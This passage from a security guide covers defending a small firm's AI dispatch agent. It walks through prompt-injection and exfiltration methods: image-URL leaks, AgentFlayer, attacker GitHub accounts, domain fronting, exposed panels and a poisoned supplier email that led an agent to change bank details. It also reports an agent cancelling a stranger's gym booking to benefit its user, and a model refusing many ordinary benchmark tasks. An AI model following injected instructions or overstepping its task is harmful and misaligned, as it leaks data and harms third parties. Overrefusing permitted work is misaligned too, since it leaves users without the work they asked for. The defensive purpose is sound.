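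A broker can prevent more of this damage if it checks the content of each request as well as its destination. Kenney and colleagues recommend using ordinary code outside the model to check the type of action and the volume of data. A rule that allows one customer record per booking would have blocked the request for 3,000 records, though the broker still couldn't distinguish a false booking from normal dispatch work.

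## What network access lets out and lets in

A credential broker keeps the example firm's keys from an attacker, but the agent can still upload 3,000 customer records to any server on the internet. To prevent this, the owner has to limit outbound connections, which the agent starts. Inbound connections, which other computers start, need separate restrictions because they can give a stranger access to the agent's controls.

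### How data leaves

An agent that has read the customer records can send them out by uploading a file with a shell command, attaching the file to an email, or copying the details into text messages.

An agent with network access can send data out while seeming only to fetch something. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) gives the example of an image whose web address ends with the stolen data. When the agent requests the image, the attacker's server can record the full address. Blocking uploads is therefore not enough, because an agent that can open any web page can send data to anyone who runs a website.

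### Enforcing an allowlist outside the agent

An outbound allowlist names the only internet addresses an agent may connect to. A separate program has to enforce the list, because writing it into the system prompt would be no more reliable than any other warning. This program is usually a proxy, which forwards requests to listed addresses and refuses the rest. Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway* describes a small proxy that refuses an unlisted address before any connection opens.

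A proxy works only if the agent can't bypass it. Anthropic runs the proxy for its programming agent outside the sandbox and gives the sandbox no other route to the internet. Docker's *Network policies* describes a similar design that also blocks connections that don't use ordinary web protocols.

OpenClaw can send its own web traffic through a proxy, but according to OpenClaw's *Network proxy*, the owner has to supply one. OpenClaw also cautions that the setting does not isolate the network at the operating-system level. A program that the agent starts from the shell might therefore bypass the proxy. To prevent this, the firm needs a firewall rule that blocks every connection from the agent's user account except those to the proxy. If the agent has its own computer, the contractor can set the rule on the office router, where the agent can't use its shell to change it.

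NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw, comes with a list of allowed connections and blocks all others. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound*, each rule specifies an address, the program that may contact it and the kind of request it may make. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" list, which includes AI providers and code-sharing sites, and a "Locked Down" list, which starts empty. The empty list suits dispatch better because an agent doesn't need code-sharing sites to book a boiler repair.

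### The example firm's allowlist

If the example firm keeps its keys in a broker on a separate machine, the agent needs only one connection, to that machine. The broker then needs six connections, five to the services whose keys it holds and one to the office mailbox, where some booking requests arrive.

| Permitted destination | What the agent uses it for | How data could still leave |
|---|---|---|
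| Field service platform | Finding customers, making bookings, preparing invoices | An invoice or note that an outsider can read |
| Calendar service | Checking technicians' hours | An event in an attacker's calendar on the same service |
| Text-messaging service | Confirmations and arrival times | A text to a stranger |
| Payments service | Payment links, checking payments | Customer details in a link's description |
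| Mail service | Reading requests and replying | An email to a stranger |
| Model provider | Running the language model | A file in an attacker's account with the same provider |

The list leaves out search engines, file-sharing sites and ClawHub. The contractor can open a connection to OpenClaw's download site to install an update and close it afterwards.

Suppose the agent now follows the poisoned booking request. It gets the customer records from the platform and tries to upload them to the attacker's server, but the firewall blocks the connection. The firewall also stops the agent from requesting an image whose web address contains the data and from downloading the attacker's program. If the contractor has turned on logging, the firewall records the blocked addresses. A heating company's agent has no reason to contact an unknown server at three in the morning, so even one such entry is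 a useful warning.

The attacker can still have the agent send the records by text. With two customers' details in each message, 3,000 records take 1,500 texts, which the $50 prepaid balance mentioned earlier would easily cover.

### When data leaves through a permitted service

*Agentic AI and Security* describes an attack of this kind called AgentFlayer. A company automatically copied support requests from the public into Jira, where its staff tracked their work. The attacker submitted a request with instructions to find login tokens and post them as a comment on the same ticket. When an employee used an AI assistant to go through the tickets, the assistant could follow those instructions, and the public could read the comment. An allowlist would not have stopped this attack, because the assistant needed access to Jira to do its work.

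Anthropic warns that its filter checks only a connection's destination, not its contents, and that permitting a broad site such as GitHub may let data out. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so an attacker can include the key to their own account in a malicious instruction. An agent that follows the instruction uploads the data to the attacker's account, and the filter allows it because GitHub is a permitted destination.

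The example firm can reduce these leaks by limiting accounts, recipients and content as well as network addresses. The broker can discard any key that arrives with a request and use only the firm's own, which keeps the data out of an attacker's account. The confirmation function already texts only the number on the booking, and it can likewise email only the address on the booking.

A limit on recipients still lets the agent text an attacker who sent a poisoned booking request, because the attacker is the customer on that booking. The texting function should therefore fill in a fixed template with the date, the arrival window and the technician's first name, and include no text written by the model. The owner can apply the same rule to invoices and to notes that customers can read online. A customer with an unusual question then has to wait for a person to reply.

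Some programs can also get around an address filter through domain fronting, which names a permitted site in the unencrypted part of a connection and a different site in the encrypted part. Anthropic recommends that firms needing protection against this use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. The example firm mostly avoids the problem because its agent can connect only to the broker.

### Working without a web browser

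Cutting off the open internet also stops some legitimate work. The example firm's agent could no longer check a supplier's website for a circulation pump, look up the manual for an unfamiliar boiler, or see that a closed bridge will add 20 minutes to a journey.

A contractor can restore the most common of these lookups with narrow functions:

- A parts function takes a part number and the name of an approved supplier, and returns a price and a stock level. The code rejects anything that doesn't have the form of a part number, so the model can't put a customer's address in the request.
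- A travel function takes two job numbers. The code reads the addresses from the field service platform, sends them to a mapping service and returns the driving time in current traffic.

The mapping company still receives customers' addresses, but the model can't choose where they go. The functions also protect the agent from poisoned web pages, because they return numbers instead of a page's text.

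If a supplier has no service that a program can query, someone in the office can download its price list each week. The boiler manual is harder to replace with a function, so the agent can leave that question for the technician. If the firm often needs open web research, it can give the job to a separate agent that has no customer data.

Anthropic's and NVIDIA's tools can also prompt a person to approve an unlisted address. As with unlisted commands, the task stops until someone responds, and a hurried owner may approve an address that only looks like a supplier's. Approving the address for a single request limits the harm from a mistake.

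### Control panels open to the internet

OpenClaw's control panel is a web page where the owner can change settings and chat with the agent. The program behind it, called the gateway, normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. By early 2026, many owners had made their panels reachable from the internet, some without a working login.

*OpenClaw Investigation* (2026), by the American research non-profit MITRE, describes how a researcher discovered hundreds of exposed panels on 25 January. The researcher could read the keys to connected services in the agent's settings file. The researcher also got the agent to use its skills and gained full administrator rights inside its container by typing requests into the chat. The panel accepted direct orders, so the researcher didn't need to hide an instruction in a customer's message.

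Krebs on Security reported a similar warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, that an outsider with access to a misconfigured panel could download months of private messages and attachments. The outsider could also hide or alter messages before the owner saw them, and send data out through the agent's existing connections, where it would look like normal traffic. At the example firm, the message history would include customers' addresses and any entry codes the agent had looked up. The outsider could also hide the complaints of customers who had received fake payment requests.

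### Why the counts differ

Published counts of exposed installations range from hundreds to more than 100,000. Modat and Censys, which both scan the internet, published their results in *Moltbot Unmasked* and *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* report two figures from SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other firms' security. CyberDesserts ran its own search of Censys data for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

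| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Method or definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–28 January | Modat | Control panels that opened over the web | 635 |
| 31 January | Censys | Web pages with a title used by OpenClaw's panel under its earlier names | 21,639 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Installations recognised by icons, certificates and domain names | 40,214 on 28,663 internet addresses |
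| February | SecurityScorecard | A later reading of its running count | More than 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Live installations that Censys identified as OpenClaw | 63,070 |

Part of the difference reflects real growth, as Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in less than a week. The definition used also affects the count. Modat found 1,487 computers that announced an OpenClaw service to their local network, but outsiders could reach a panel on only 88 of them.

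Counts of installations exposed to the internet can differ even for the same days. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of more than 500,000 in late March, about eight times the figure from CyberDesserts. The fall from 135,000 to 63,070 is also uncertain because the two figures come from different scanners, although CyberDesserts considers their methods comparable.

These figures don't count victims or separate small businesses from hobbyists. Most of the panels Censys saw still required a token, a long password that the program generates. SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could run their own code on 12,812 of the first 40,214 installations it found, about a third, and take control of them. The security company Intruder reported seeing real attacks, including credential theft.

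Some of the danger comes from old software. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) notes that 78 percent of the installations in SecurityScorecard's first count still carried one of OpenClaw's earlier names, so they probably lacked January's security fixes. The analysis also disputes the claim that OpenClaw exposed its panel by default, because an ordinary installation accepted only local connections. The ready-made Docker setup, however, accepted connections from the surrounding network.

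Attackers look for these panels too. According to CyberDesserts, on 31 March 9,993 internet addresses were probing the port, or numbered channel, on which OpenClaw's gateway usually accepts connections. The monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use the same port, so not every probe was aimed at OpenClaw.

### The malicious-link flaw

In January 2026, an owner who had kept the panel off the internet could still lose control of the agent by opening one malicious link. The security company depthfirst explains the flaw in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026).

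OpenClaw's control panel accepted a gateway address from a link and connected to it without asking the owner. It also sent the owner's login token to that address, which could belong to an attacker. The gateway didn't check which website a connection came from, so a malicious page could use the owner's browser, running on the same computer, to reach a gateway that was closed to the internet.

With the token, the attacker could turn off approval for commands, move them out of the sandbox and run any program on the computer. The owner didn't have to type or approve anything. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. OpenClaw fixed it in that version by making the panel ask for confirmation before connecting to a new gateway. depthfirst advised owners to update and to replace any token that might have leaked.

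The example firm receives links from strangers every day, and someone in the office may open one on the computer that runs the agent. Managing the agent from a browser that staff use for nothing else reduces this risk. A firewall rule on the router would also have limited the damage, because the stolen token gave the attacker control of OpenClaw's settings but not the router's.

### Keeping the panel private

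OpenClaw's *Network exposure* lists local-only binding as the default on ordinary computers, meaning that the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. In a container, the gateway accepts connections on every network the container belongs to, so the host's settings determine who can reach it. Docker can also pass outside connections to a container despite a firewall rule that seems to block them, so the contractor has to add a separate rule for Docker.

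Other programs on the computer need the same check. In August, Waqas (2026) reported in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that NemoClaw had left a local model server open to malicious websites, which could plant lasting instructions in the agent. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) traces the flaw to a setting that made the server accept connections from outside the computer. NVIDIA had fixed it on macOS and Linux by 25 August, but not on Windows. A firm with a good outbound allowlist can therefore still be exposed to inbound connections.

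OpenClaw's gateway now requires a login by default and won't start on a wider network without one. OpenClaw creates a token during setup, and its security check warns about any token or password shorter than 24 characters. Anyone who holds this shared secret has full control of the agent, so the owner can't use it to give a contractor limited access.

An owner can manage the agent from a van without putting the panel on the internet by using a private network such as Tailscale. Approved phones and computers can then connect as though they were in the office, while the panel remains local-only. The owner should check the mode, because OpenClaw's *Tailscale* describes two: Serve, which limits access to the private network, and Funnel, which makes the panel public behind a shared password. A private network would probably have prevented METR's loss, since a stranger could not have reached the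 dashboard, whose login was faulty.

The contractor can close the panel and still receive bookings by email and text. The agent can collect email through an outgoing connection to the mail service. If the text-messaging service has to deliver messages to a web address at the firm, the contractor can open only that address and reject anything without the service's digital signature.

The owner can test this by turning off Wi-Fi and the private network on a phone, then trying to open the panel over mobile data. If even a login page appears, the contractor should close the panel to the internet. OpenClaw advises owners of an overexposed gateway to replace its token or password and any affected keys, and to review the agent's recent activity.

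## Dividing the work so that no agent holds too much

The poisoned booking request does damage because one agent reads the request, looks up customers and sends texts. Limits on commands, keys and connections narrow each of these abilities. The owner can also divide them among separate agents, so that an attacker who misleads one agent doesn't gain all three.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

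Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents this attack, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out.

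Willison was warning people who combine tools themselves. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product but can't protect a combination of tools that a customer has put together, such as the example firm's agent with its five keys.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

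- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as cancelling a job or replacing a supplier's bank details. A new session starts with none of the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

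The two rules differ when an attack steals nothing. Suppose a poisoned message makes the agent cancel tomorrow's jobs. No data leaves the firm, so the trifecta doesn't cover the attack, but the Rule of Two does. Willison (simonw, 2025) welcomed this wider coverage in *New prompt injection papers*, but soon updated the post with a caveat. The Rule of Two permits an agent without private data to both read untrusted text and change state, and that combination can still do harm. For example, an agent without access to customer data could fill the week with false bookings.

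Neither rule covers an agent's own mistakes. As far as Crane's account shows, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had not read any untrusted text, so it would have satisfied the Rule of Two.

### The example firm's single agent

The example firm's agent has every property on both lists. It reads strangers' messages through five channels, can search 3,000 customer records, and can send texts, make bookings and prepare invoices.

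The functions described earlier reduce the danger without removing any of the properties. A lookup that returns one record still gives access to private data, and a confirmation from a template still goes outside the firm. Under both rules, a property is either present or absent, so the agent fails them with or without these functions, even though it is much safer with them.

Meta's example of an email assistant suggests three ways to comply, and each has a drawback for a booking line:

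- The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, but a heating company's new customers are all strangers.
- It could work without private data, but then it couldn't recognise a returning customer.
- It could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them, but then someone would have to check the confirmations that go out at night.

*Agentic AI and Security* recommends splitting a task into stages that each lack at least one part of the trifecta. In its example, one session writes a research plan, a second with only web access does the research, and a third uses the results. A person reads each document passed from one stage to the next. Without this review, a malicious instruction on a web page could be carried in the document to a session that can act on it.

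### What function limits stop

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) measured how much narrow permissions protect an agent and what happens when several such agents work together. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, with only about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers have machine-checked proofs that the code meets its specification in certain configurations.

Alhindi put each agent and each tool in a separate compartment. An agent could call a function only if the designer had given it a channel to that function. The kernel blocked every other call, regardless of the model's output.

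The first test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in a simulated world, such as paying a bill or summarising a chat channel. It hides an attacker's instruction in the data returned by the agent's tools, then scores whether the agent completes the task and whether the attack succeeds. Alhindi used 37 tasks without an attack and 249 cases with one, and ran each three times with GPT-4o mini. Both arrangements gave the model the full list of functions, so only the permissions differed.

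| Result | Agent could call every function | Agent could call only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

Successful attacks fell from 358 to 52 in 747 runs. Under attack, the model attempted 2,095 unauthorized calls, and the kernel blocked them all.

Alhindi found that neither difference in completed tasks was statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could have missed a real drop. A fall from 68 to 58 percent would mean losing about one in seven completed tasks. One plausible cause is that the model sometimes tried to call a function the task didn't require, and the kernel blocked the call. Showing the model only the functions it is allowed to use might avoid some of these failures.

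GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and newer ones resist injection much better, so the 48 percent does not describe a current agent. Another of Alhindi's tests depends less on the model, because a script took the model's place and made every call the attack required, as a malicious add-on might. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when it could call every function. When it was limited to the task's functions, the kernel blocked 181 of those attacks, or 73 percent.

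The results cover only banking and Slack, two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The permissions were also nearly ideal, because Alhindi took the list of functions for each task from the benchmark's own reference solution. A designer normally has to grant permissions before knowing the task.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two requests about the same item on a software project's issue list. An agent asked to comment on the item needs to write in one box, while an agent asked to summarise it only needs to read. The example firm's next message could be a booking, a cancellation or a question about an invoice, so a single agent needs functions for all three. Separate agents for separate jobs come closer to the conditions in Alhindi's test.

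A small firm can apply the result without seL4 by using fixed functions under separate logins on an ordinary computer. This imposes similar limits, with weaker guarantees against flaws in the operating system. Most agent software can't run directly on seL4, and Alhindi's prototype ran on an emulated computer in a configuration that the proofs don't cover.

### An accounts team that broke the rule

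Alhindi also built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. Each agent satisfied the Rule of Two on its own.

| Agent | Untrusted text it reads directly | Private data | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Suppliers' emails | None | Nothing |
| Invoice | None | Orders and receipts | The shared ledger |
| Coordinator | None | Bank status | Suppliers' bank details, the ledger, and which agents keep running |
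| Approval | None | Orders and receipts | Payment approvals and the ledger |
| Payment | None | Bank status | Payments and the ledger |

But the agents also passed text to one another. The email agent gave each invoice to the invoice agent, which reported to the coordinator and wrote notes in the ledger, where the approval and payment agents could read them. Text from a supplier could therefore reach all four agents that had private data and could change something.

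Alhindi's program finds such routes before the team starts work. It draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever text can pass between them, then follows the arrows. Let U be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, P the set that private data can reach, and C the set that can change something or send it out. The team breaks the rule if

U ∩ P ∩ C ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one agent belongs to all three sets. An owner can do the same check on paper by drawing a box for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's output becomes another's input. The drawing has to include shared notes, which are easy to forget.

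To test the danger, Alhindi sent the team a malicious email from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice, announced a new bank account, and told any AI assistant to update the supplier's details before approving the invoice. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs. In seven of those runs, the coordinator changed the supplier's bank account, and in one of the seven it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers.

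The attacker received no money during the test because the approval agent had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. But the next payment would have gone to the new account.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term "confused deputy" for an agent that misuses its own access at another's request. The paper's system, SEAgent, labels every agent, tool and database, and blocks forbidden routes between them. It stopped all the attacks tested and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that gives each tool its own model, reduced the task success rate by up to 34 percent in the same evaluation. Dividing the work can therefore leave more tasks unfinished if the parts don't work together well.

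### A parser in place of the email agent

Alhindi repaired the accounts team by replacing one agent with a parser, an ordinary program with no language model. The parser extracted the only details the team needed from a supplier's email (the invoice number, order number, total and supplier) and discarded the rest. If an email contained no invoice, the parser reported that and passed on nothing else.

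In 40 more runs with the same poisoned email, no supplier's account changed. Forty runs are too few to rule out an occasional success, but no part of the note reached any agent in any run, so the models had no instruction to follow. The result covers one team, one model and one attack email.

The parser doesn't check whether an invoice is genuine. An attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox can still send a false invoice with plausible fields, and the approval agent may accept it.

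### A new intake for the example firm

Willison also discussed "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections", which describes six patterns for resisting injection. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, so it covers the kinds of agent that can do useful work today and still resist attack. Booking boiler repairs is a narrow enough job for a safer design.

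In the example firm's new intake, a web booking goes through five steps:

1. The customer enters a phone number, chooses an address from a postal list, and picks a fault and a half-day from menus. A notes box remains for anything else.
2. Ordinary code checks that the address is in the service area and that every other value is on its list or in the right format. It saves the notes in the job record without showing them to a model.
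3. The scheduling agent receives the fault type, district, half-day and technicians' free slots, and picks a technician and a time.
4. The booking function checks that the slot is still free and that the technician is qualified, then creates the job.
5. The confirmation function fills in a template and texts it to the number on the booking.

If the notes box contains the poisoned paragraph, that text stays in the job record for a technician to read and never reaches the scheduling agent. Even if a malicious instruction did reach the agent, it could not make the agent send out the customer list, because the agent cannot search customer records or write a text message.

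Code has to restrict every field that a model reads. If a "name" field accepts 500 characters, an attacker can put an instruction in it, just as in a notes field. The scheduling agent doesn't need the customer's name, so the code leaves it out.

Emails, texts and voicemails don't arrive as form fields. The cheapest fix is an automatic reply with a link to the form, but some customers with no heating will call a competitor instead. The firm can add a separate model, the reader, which has no access to tools or customer records and only converts each message into the form's fields. The code then rejects any value that isn't on the permitted list. An attacker can still trick the reader into choosing "leak" instead of "annual service", but can't get a sentence through to the scheduling agent.

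Calendar invitations can go through the same code, which takes the date and time and discards the description.

| Part | Text from strangers | Private data | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader (model) | The whole message | None | Choose values from fixed lists |
| Scheduling agent (model) | None | Technicians' schedules | Book one job in a free slot |
| Confirmation function (ordinary code) | None | Phone number and booking details | Send one template |

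This arrangement and each of its parts satisfy the Rule of Two if the code between the reader and the scheduling agent passes on only checked values. But it loses some of an agent's advantages, because the intake can't negotiate an unusual time or answer a question that has no template.

### Free text and the remaining exposure

A menu can't replace every description of a fault. "It bangs for ten minutes after the heating comes on, but only upstairs" may help a technician decide which parts to bring. The technician can read that sentence in the platform's app without any model processing it.

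If the owner wants a model to summarise long descriptions, that model needs only the description, and its output should go only to the technician. A malicious description could still produce a false summary, perhaps with a link to a fake boiler manual or a phone number to call. The app should label the summary as based on the customer's words and turn off any links. Complaints, warranty questions and other messages that don't fit the form go to someone in the office.

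The new intake also leaves these problems:

- A stranger can make a false booking with valid values and waste a technician's journey.
- A customer who falsely reports an emergency can delay people who really have one.
- Someone who knows a customer's phone number can try to move or cancel that customer's job. The code can text the number on file and wait for a reply before changing anything.

The redesign doesn't cover the other work the owner gives an agent. The owner may ask for a list of overdue invoices on Friday, then on Monday ask the agent to tell customers about a delay. Nobody can prepare a form for every request, and the agent may read poisoned customer notes while carrying one out.

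### Checking the details of an action

Limiting which functions an agent can call doesn't control how it uses the permitted ones. About half the attacks that got past Alhindi's limits used a function called "send_money". The agent needed it to pay a bill, and the attacker's instruction changed the recipient.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with rules about the details of each action, such as one that allows a chat message only if the recipient is "alice". Ordinary code checks every requested action against the rules and blocks anything that no rule allows. For the example firm, a rule could limit payment links to $500 or forbid refunds.

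Because the right rules depend on the task, a language model writes the first set from the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any action the old ones blocked. If not, Progent applies the change automatically; otherwise the change needs approval, which a person can give or the owner can automate.

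Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, with little change in completed tasks. Shi and colleagues got this result even though they automatically approved every loosening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. The initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5 percent, and it fell to zero when a person reviewed the changes. Only 6 percent of rule changes needed approval.

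Progent did less well on a second benchmark, ASB, where the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that malicious text in a tool's result may lead the update step to loosen those rules. The solver detects the loosening, but this helps only if someone refuses the change. Progent also can't stop misuse that the rules allow, such as a false booking with ordinary details.

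Progent takes moderate work to set up. A contractor can redirect the agent's connections through a proxy without changing the agent's code. But the proxy doesn't cover tools built into the agent, so OpenClaw's built-in shell would probably remain unchecked. Adding Progent to the agent's code covers built-in tools too and takes a few lines, but someone has to maintain them.

For repeated tasks, the firm can get the same protection by limiting what each function can do. Just as the confirmation function texts only the number on the booking, a payment function can be written to pay only the bank account on file for a supplier. The owner then has to make sure that no agent can change the account on file.

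### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, controls actions based on where their data came from. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of little progress towards a robust solution.

Suppose the owner asks an agent to text everyone booked for Thursday that the technicians are running an hour late. CaMeL handles the request with two models:

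1. A planning model sees the owner's request and descriptions of the tools, but no customer data. It writes a short program that fetches Thursday's bookings, takes the phone number from each and sends the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
3. If the program needs to understand a customer's note, it passes the note to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
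4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the origin of the values against the firm's rules.

A poisoned note can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program without seeing the note. The note might still make the second model return a false phone number, but a rule can block any text message whose recipient came from a note instead of the booking's phone field. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the same protection against an instruction that changes a recipient's address.

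An attacker can still influence choices built into the program. If the program sends the emergency technician whenever a note mentions gas, anyone can trigger that visit by typing "gas" in a note.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent figures on how dividing the work affects task completion. The researchers adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised ones, then measured how many of 97 tasks each model completed when there was no attack. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its figures cover the other 45. The last column shows results for multi-CaMeL, the researchers' version of CaMeL for teams of agents.

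| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program in advance, so the agent couldn't add a step if a result showed that the task needed one. Stronger models had a smaller drop in completed tasks, but even GPT-5.5 completed about one-seventh fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. Someone also has to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the planning model can't look at a result before writing the code that reads it.

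Running CaMeL on each agent cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. GPT-5.5 had already resisted every attack without CaMeL, so for that model CaMeL had a drawback and no measurable benefit in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their methods might still succeed against CaMeL. They also ran it without any rules about the origin of data, so they did not measure how well such rules work or how many more tasks the rules would block.

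The few successful attacks against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a team of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent's program inserted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outsider. Multi-CaMeL keeps instructions and data in separate channels between agents, and no attack succeeded against it in the benchmark.

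CaMeL isn't very useful for the example firm's booking line. Its planning model has to work from a trusted request, and booking requests come from strangers. The steps are also the same for every booking, so a contractor can write the program once, as in the new intake. CaMeL is better suited to the owner's varied requests, but given the measured drop in completed tasks, a small firm may prefer to give those requests to an agent that can read records and prepare drafts but can't send or change anything.

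## Approval, limits and undo for permitted actions

An agent with permission to move bookings can move the wrong ones. However narrow the example firm makes its agent's access, some part of the system still has to be able to cancel Thursday's boiler service, and the same permission can cancel another customer's service or every job that day.

The owner can require a person's approval for some actions, cap the number or value of others, and make mistakes reversible. All three take time, and approval catches fewer errors than an owner might expect.

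### What can go wrong in dispatch

Dispatch mistakes quickly affect customers and technicians. If an agent cancels 40 jobs overnight by mistake, eight technicians start the morning with no work and 40 households wait for technicians who won't arrive.

| Harm | How permitted actions could cause it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mass cancellation | The agent applies one customer's request to the whole day | Documented at a trucking company, where human intruders deleted bookings; inferred for agents |
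| Missed emergency | The agent files a gas smell or burst pipe as routine work | Inferred |
| Technician sent to a false address | A stranger makes a plausible booking, or changes the address on a real one | Inferred |
| Load sent to a false address | A thief changes the destination of a delivery | Documented in freight, by human criminals |
| Entry code sent to a stranger | The agent answers a message from someone posing as the customer | Inferred |
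| Customer loses a place in the queue | The agent cancels one person's booking to help another | Documented with an agent, at a gym |

The inferred harms follow from the access the example firm's original agent has, but the table does not show how often any of them happens.

### False dispatch in freight

The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes criminals who steal freight by taking over a trucking company's accounts, accepting shipments in its name and changing the destination. The company may learn of this only when brokers call about missing loads. The FBI estimated that cargo theft of all kinds caused nearly $725 million in losses in the United States and Canada in 2025, 60 percent more than in 2024.

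Proofpoint's *Remote access, real cargo* relays one trucking company's account from Reddit. Intruders who had gained remote control of its systems deleted bookings, blocked the dispatcher's notifications and added their own device to the dispatcher's phone extension. They then booked loads in the company's name. This is a single post, but the malicious link it describes closely resembled one Proofpoint's researchers had been tracking. The same criminals targeted businesses of every size, including small family firms.

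Cargo theft by deception also seems to be declining more slowly than ordinary theft. Truckers News' *Fewer, but more valuable, cargo thefts occurred during second quarter* (2026) reports that incidents classed as theft fell from 488 to 378 in a year, while fictitious pickups, in which a criminal poses as the carrier, fell only slightly.

These sources describe people deceiving other people. A dispatch agent that accepts address changes by email could make the theft easier, because the thief might need only one convincing message. Verisk (2026), which supplies data to insurers, warned in September that a change of address or contact after pickup can bypass checks that cover only the choice of carrier. A rental yard faces a similar risk when an excavator is already on the truck and someone sends a message that the building site has moved.

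The FBI recommends verifying shipments through a second channel. Before changing the destination, the rental yard can call the customer at a number that was on file before the message arrived. A change of phone number needs the same check, since a thief could otherwise change the number first and then answer the call.

### The gym waiting list

An agent can also harm a customer when nobody is attacking it. In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that software developer Andrew Bird had asked an assistant to book a popular morning gym class. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates the event to 30 April and identifies the assistant as OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6.

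The agent found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by cancelling the first person's place, which moved Bird up to third. When Bird asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, it replied, "bad news — I can't add them back," according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026).

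Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The story comes largely from Bird's own account, but a later experiment makes it more credible. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the security firm Aikido built an imitation booking system with the same two flaws and ran the same model on it ten times. The agent got around the booking limit in nine runs, five of them after the first message. In two runs it cancelled another user's reservation, although the researchers had never told it to exploit a flaw.

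Aikido tested one version of OpenClaw on one invented application, with the model's extended reasoning turned off. Its researchers thought more reasoning would probably lead to more refusals, so the rates don't apply to agents in general.

Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), gives the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

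The example firm could be in the gym's position as well as Bird's, because some customers will use agents to fill in its booking form. In Aikido's imitation system, only the website enforced the booking limit, so an agent could get around it by sending requests directly to the server. The firm's contractor should put every booking rule in the code that creates or cancels a job. That code should also check that a job belongs to the person cancelling it.

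### Choosing more power than a task needs

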